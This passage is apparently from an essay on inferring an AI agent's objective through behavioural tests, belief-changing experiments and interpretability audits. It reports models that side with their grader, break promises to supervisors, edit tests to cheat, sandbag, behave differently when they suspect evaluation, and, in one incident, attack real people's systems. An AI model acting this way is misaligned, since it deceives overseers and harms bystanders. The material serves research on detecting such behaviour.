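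The household example shows what an observer gains by modelling search. Suppose five of the allocator's ten decisions involve one-page files and five involve files of two hundred pages. The allocator picks the poorer household in all five decisions with short files and in three of the five with long ones. A welfare-maximiser that gets short files right 99 percent of the time and has to guess on long ones would produce this pattern with probability $0.99^5 \times 0.5^5 = 0.030$. That is 30 times as likely as under indifference, whereas the model with a constant error rate of 10 percent gave odds of only 4.4 to 1. The total is still eight out of ten, but the odds are higher because the observer has taken into account that both mistakes occurred on long files.

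These methods assume that the agent searches for acts that score well. That assumption excludes backwards planners, so the methods don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. An observer who uses them may also mistake one kind of agent for another. An allocator that cares only about households with short files would make the same ten choices as a welfare-maximiser that lacks the time to read long ones. To tell the two apart, the observer could summarise each long file on one page. The welfare-maximiser's choices would then improve, while the other allocator would go on choosing at random among the households it doesn't care about.

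The agent's beliefs are also unknown. An allocator that favours thatched houses may do so only because it believes thatch is a sign of poverty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an observer can infer about an agent's model of the world from its behaviour. In general, the observer can work out a range of things the agent might do in new conditions, but not which one it will do.

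### Tests on which the candidates disagree

If two objectives recommend the same choices, recording more of those choices doesn't help us tell them apart. Suppose one allocator aims at welfare, another aims to help households with thatched roofs, and both make mistakes 10 percent of the time. If the poorer household always has the thatched roof, the odds between the two objectives stay even however many choices we record. Now suppose the poorer household always has a tin roof and the richer one has a thatched holiday cottage. Eight choices out of ten for the poorer household then favour the welfare objective by $9^6$, or about 531,000, to 1. Even if both allocators made mistakes 40 percent of the time, the odds would be about 11 to 1.

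In the earlier example, pressing a button lights a lamp, and the system is rewarded when the lamp lights. The system may have learned to value pressing the button, lighting the lamp or getting the reward, and its behaviour in training fits all three. We can distinguish these possibilities by adding a lever and changing the wiring.

| What the system values | The button does nothing, and the lever lights the lamp and earns reward | The button earns reward without lighting the lamp, and the lever lights the lamp without reward |
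|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button | presses the button | presses the button |
| Light from the lamp | pulls the lever | pulls the lever |
| Reward | pulls the lever | presses the button |

Neither arrangement is enough by itself, but each objective produces a different pair of responses.

The system also has to know about the new wiring. One that values lamplight will keep pressing a dead button if it thinks the button still works, and an observer could easily conclude that it values pressing. If the system learns the wiring by trial and error, the rewards it earns may change what it values, so it is better to show or describe the wiring to it and then record its choices without further training. The observer should also check that the system can operate the lever. Otherwise a lack of skill could look like a preference for the button, just as skill at avoiding obstacles made the CoinRun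 agent seem to be looking for the coin.

Such tests can only distinguish between objectives that somebody has thought of. If the system values only the click that both the button and the lever make, it has no reason to prefer either, and its choices might match any row of the table by accident. Repeating each test would reveal this, because the system would not choose consistently.

### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

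Reward is one of the hardest proxies to test for in a language model. Developers train models with automated graders that score their answers. A model that aims to score well with the grader behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguish the two by changing what a model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards affect its behaviour.

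Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may not believe the claim, or may recognise that it is being tested and do what it thinks the tester wants. The models were instead trained on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents that describe a world in which the claim is true. The documents describe what graders and others prefer but never how AI models respond, so a model can't copy a response from them.

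Early attempts also showed that changing one belief isn't enough. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which European law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model might do what a grader rewards because it infers that users want it too. The researchers therefore put the two in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the alternative, while another copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the copies use $f$:

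$$\text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \text{rate}(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

If this is positive, the model's behaviour matches the grader's preference. The main results use log-odds instead of the rate, because the rate can hide an effect when a model almost always or almost never uses a style.

The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader and users, the documents covered OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, a control that was expected to matter little. Before using the method on models with unknown aims, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On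 three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during one run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each version to cover every pair of authorities, every style and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the three other authorities rose from the earliest version to the latest. The estimated probability of a real increase was above 99.9 percent in each case. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

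The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the estimated probability that later versions sided with the grader against users more than earlier ones did was only 17 percent.

A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants tasks finished.

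| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds that the early version would break its promise were twice as high when it believed the grader rewards finishing as when it believed the grader wants honesty. For the late version, they were about 68 times as high. A test that involved falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar pattern. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so the large difference comes mainly from how much more honest it became when it thought the grader wanted honesty.

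The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests meant to check their work. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average difference in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points on one style. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which agrees with Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

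Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the trend in o3. Later versions reason for longer and mention the invented documents more often, so they might just remember them better. But the trend remained among answers of similar length. It also remained among answers in which the model correctly recalled who wanted what, though on the ten additional sets of tasks these made up at most 1.1 percent of the early version's answers. Both the early and late versions could report the new beliefs accurately when asked, and the late version did not find documents about the grader especially convincing.

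The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents might have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers did not compare them broadly with the originals. The researchers also had to revise the method repeatedly to get reliable results, so a result of zero for a new model might only mean that the method needs further revision. Finally, the test can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

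The same design could test whether an allocator uses thatch to pursue welfare. One copy of the allocator would read documents in which thatch is a sign of poverty and tin a sign of wealth, and the other would read the reverse. An allocator that meets Railton's condition would favour thatched homes in the first case and tin-roofed homes in the second, while one that values thatch itself would favour thatched homes in both. A reward-seeker might also favour whichever roof is a sign of poverty, if it thought its grader wanted the poor to get the grants. The documents would therefore also have to say that the grader wants the rich to get them.

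### When the agent suspects a test

All these tests assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, which is now doubtful for the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

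An agent that can usually tell when it is being tested could hide its objective from an observer. Suppose an allocator prefers to fund thatched cottages, but gives the grant to the poorer household 90 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of trials, it will choose the poorer household in about 87 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for an honest welfare-maximiser with the same error rate. An observer would need several hundred trials to notice the difference, yet in ordinary use, when the allocator doesn't suspect a test, it would fund the cottages 90 percent of the time.

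The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, since a model can consider that it is being tested and still act as it would have otherwise. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more relevant measure from Anthropic's own audits. A second model examined readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal states and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

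A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This difference may partly depend on what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle may try to get around it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where the absolute rates didn't match those in real use.

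Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion helps less than it used to. GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps (also reported by 凤凰网科技), whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model could easily work out that it is being tested without writing that down. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

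Højmark and colleagues reduce the problem, but don't remove it, by putting the crucial information in training documents instead of the prompt and by measuring something as innocuous as quotation marks. In the test with the promise, one copy of the late o3 considered in its reasoning whether the scenario was a test of its honesty, concluded the grader would probably just run the code, and broke the promise. For a reward-seeker, though, guessing what a test rewards is part of the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

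When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of its objective, but its bad behaviour is less affected. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack the systems of real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is a simulation.

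## Looking inside the network, and scoring the proxy that is found

An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test still has to compute its choices, and researchers with access to its network can record every number in that computation. These numbers are called *activations*, and it is hard to tell which of them, if any, amount to an objective.

### What would count as finding one

Researchers usually start with a linear probe. They record the activations $h$ while an allocator processes a household's data, then fit weights $v$ so that $v \cdot h$ matches a quantity such as how poor the household is. If this readout is accurate for new households, the network contains information about that quantity.

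Being able to read poverty from the network doesn't show that the network uses it to make choices. An allocator that reads files probably also has readable information about roofs, children and street names, whichever of these decides the grant. Before we call poverty its objective, the readout must predict its choices, including cases where poverty and thatch favor different households. Changing the poverty signal must also change the choices. If researchers raise the signal for household B above the one for household A, the grant should move to B.

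*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, sets the same standard for any feature that is supposed to be causal. It also warns that such edits are fragile evidence, because their effects depend on the layer, the strength of the edit and the prompt, and because an edit may accidentally activate a correlated feature.

### A mouse that follows an edited signal

An early success came from a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When it was later placed elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

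*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. The network therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

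The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers noticed that 11 of these channels were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent.

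They then set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But it was hard to steer to some places, and moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels. The network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

### Plans without the reasons for them

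In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game without a built-in planner. They used probes to read out, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these readouts formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving, as we would expect if the network was searching.

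To test whether the routes guided behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. They edited the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never use and the long route as the one it would start on. The player then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 percent for edits in random directions. Edits to make it push a box along the long route worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases.

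In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans. Certain channels store future moves, and learned connections extend these routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps so that an alternative can emerge. In an earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network's stored plan predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. This network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and training had encouraged this when the extra computation was worth the delay.

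These networks appear to search, which Hubinger and colleagues require of a learned optimiser. But the researchers found only the plan, not the standard the network uses to choose between plans. The player that took the long way round still solved the level. The same kind of finding in an allocator would show which household it was about to fund, but not the standard it used to choose that household.

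### Goals and values in language models

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked inside a language model for a representation of the next step in its work on a list of coding tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, in a 32-billion-parameter model. Three tokens before the model began a step, a description generated from these heads' output matched that step more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers copied the heads' output on a Python program into the model's processing of an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same operation in C++ in about 87 percent of cases. The heads therefore encoded the operation separately from the code needed to perform it.

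Cutting these heads off from the task description barely affected the model's performance, though. The researchers had to cut off 250 heads to cause a sharp drop. They propose that as the model writes, it keeps rereading the goal from the instructions and comparing it with the progress so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. If an allocator's prompt tells it to maximise welfare, its objective might likewise be that sentence as the model interprets it each time, and a search of its weights for a stored welfare function might find nothing.

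An objective also has to rank options, so a readout of how good each action is would be closer to what we want. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three language models navigating a small grid with hidden obstacles, to estimate how far the model would be from its destination after each possible move. The probes identified the best move in about 98 percent or more of situations, while the models chose it in only 41 to 64 percent.

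The researchers had trained the probes on correct distances, so some of this accuracy may come from the probes rather than the models. But the probes also ranked moves correctly when the model had to take a detour and counting squares to the destination would mislead. So the models seem to have had information they did not act on. For a bounded agent, this is a different failure from lacking the time to work out the best act.

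Editing the activations along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues had more success with edits based on how the activations change when an action's value actually changes. Combined with the probe, these edits raised one model's average score in a simulated online shop from 0.358 to 0.452. So the best direction for reading a quantity from the activations may not be the best one for changing that quantity.

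*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on one of the same models, GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers replaced activations in one layer with those from a run where the agent or its goal was somewhere else. The model's next move did not change in any of 456 attempts. This failure could mean that the model had no usable representation of the goal, that the edit was in the wrong direction, or that other layers carried the same information.

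### Nobody has located aggregate welfare

No published study appears to have found aggregate welfare, or anything close to it, inside a trained network. Researchers have decoded the position of cheese, routes for boxes, the next step of a program and the distance to a destination. They could check each readout against the maze, the game or the code. A probe for welfare would need cases in which everyone's welfare was already known.

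Still, we can say what such a finding would look like. Let $z$ be a readout that might represent weighted aggregate welfare. If researchers change the description of an outcome so that person $i$ is better off by $\Delta u_i$ and nobody else is affected, the readout should change by

$$\Delta z = w_i\,\Delta u_i .$$

In the earlier example of households with incomes of 1,000 and 10,000, raising either income by 10 percent adds 0.095 to that household's welfare, so a readout of equally weighted welfare should rise by the same amount in both cases. A readout of total income would rise by 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Researchers would then have to edit $z$ by equal amounts for each household and check that the allocator's choices shifted equally.

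### Audits with planted secrets

Researchers can test how well inspection works by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind in 2025, and auditors have since used several of their techniques.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people received five models. Another team had modified two of them to underperform deliberately on some tests. The auditors could prompt the models, read transcripts and use probes for deception. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three unmodified ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if they had judged them all unmodified.

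Training was the most effective method. A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming. The hidden property in this game was a habit of underperforming, which need not involve an objective. The other team was also trying to fool the auditors, so a proxy that arose by accident might be easier to find.

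In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
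|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Edits to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the network's activations. Tools that did use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made little difference for models that had learned from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could bring up the right evidence without helping, because the agent used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

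One of the planted behaviours concerned animal welfare, and the agent identified it in 60 of 64 runs using only chat. But the agent only had to name a tendency. To judge that tendency as a proxy for aggregate welfare, we would need to know which animals the model counts, how it weighs them and whether it would change its behaviour if it learned that it was doing harm.

A newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. AI auditors with the tool also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model,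 even without access to its training data. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so auditors still need to confirm the descriptions by other methods.

### Neurons that are easier to read

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence behind their long-held view that individual neurons are a poor place to look for meaning. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks pack unrelated concepts together. But cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped outline, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* explains. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The figure depends on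 how weak activity is treated and what counts as one job.

Other work points to the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

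If these results hold up, candidate proxies will be easier to find. Researchers might trace an allocator's decision back to a neuron that responds to thatched roofs, switch it off and see whether the grants change. They would not have to guess beforehand that thatch matters, as they do when they design a behavioural test.

An objective can still be spread across many readable neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, and a sum over people would probably be spread at least as widely. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind similarly objects that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. Omissions are even harder to detect, because there may be no neuron for a person the proxy ignores.

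To show that an agent has no other objective, researchers would need a nearly complete account of its network. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has such an account as its main aim. It now concentrates on monitoring models for hidden misbehaviour and finding the causes of particular incidents (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Scoring the proxy

Suppose researchers find that the quantity driving an allocator's choices is the welfare of people on the tax register. They can then calculate that quantity for plans the allocator has never considered, and look for harmful plans it would favour. The table lists five plans for a district. Each number is the change in welfare compared with doing nothing.

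| Plan | People on the register (the proxy) | Everyone else | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every clinic | −60 | −40 | −100 |
| End food aid | −50 | −30 | −80 |
| Divert the river to registered farms | +40 | −45 | −5 |
| Build a road | +30 | −10 | +20 |
| Dig public wells | +25 | +5 | +30 |

To find out whom the proxy leaves out, researchers can change one person's welfare at a time and see whether the proxy changes. They should then estimate how much of the welfare at stake belongs to those people, since a headcount can be misleading. For example, a few unregistered families might bear most of the loss of 45 from diverting the river.

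The proxy's correlation with total welfare is 0.95, but it ranks the three best plans in exactly the reverse order, and among them the correlation is close to −1. An allocator that maximises the proxy will therefore divert the river and lower total welfare by 5, when it could have dug wells and raised it by 30. The overall correlation is high because the proxy correctly gives very low scores to the first two plans, which the allocator would not have chosen anyway.

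A score should therefore include the welfare produced by the plan that the proxy ranks highest. A random sample of plans could easily miss that one, as in the railway example, so researchers should also measure the true effects of the plans with the highest proxy scores. They should repeat this with longer lists of plans, because a more thorough search can find worse errors.

Suppose that in a drought, diverting the river would cost everyone else 90 instead of 45, while the other numbers stay the same. The proxy still gives this plan a score of 40 and the allocator still chooses it, but total welfare now falls by 50. The shortfall from the best plan grows from 35 to 80. Researchers should test the proxy under each condition they expect and report the worst result alongside the average.

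*Loss against the best feasible rule.* Measuring proxy loss against the best plan may blame the allocator for something it could not have known. Suppose it can't measure the welfare of unregistered people but can see which plans take water from their land. It could then reject those plans and maximise the proxy among the rest, which would lead it to build the road. If no rule that it could follow does better, the original loss of 35 splits into two parts:

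$$\underbrace{30-(-5)}_{\text{loss against the best plan}} = \underbrace{20-(-5)}_{\text{avoidable: }25} + \underbrace{30-20}_{\text{unavoidable: }10}.$$

The avoidable part of the loss is the better measure of the proxy, and the unavoidable part is the gain that better information would bring. A proxy that looks poor can still be the best one available. In the two-household example, the guess based on roofs falls 0.12 short of the best choice, but none of that loss is avoidable if the allocator can see only roofs and no other rule based on them does better.

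Researchers may not know the best feasible rule, but they can compare the proxy with the best rule they have found. The avoidable loss is at least as large as the difference in performance between the two.

These scores describe the allocator only if the quantity they measure drives its choices. In Luo and colleagues' grid, the readout of distance would have scored almost perfectly, even though the models kept choosing worse moves.
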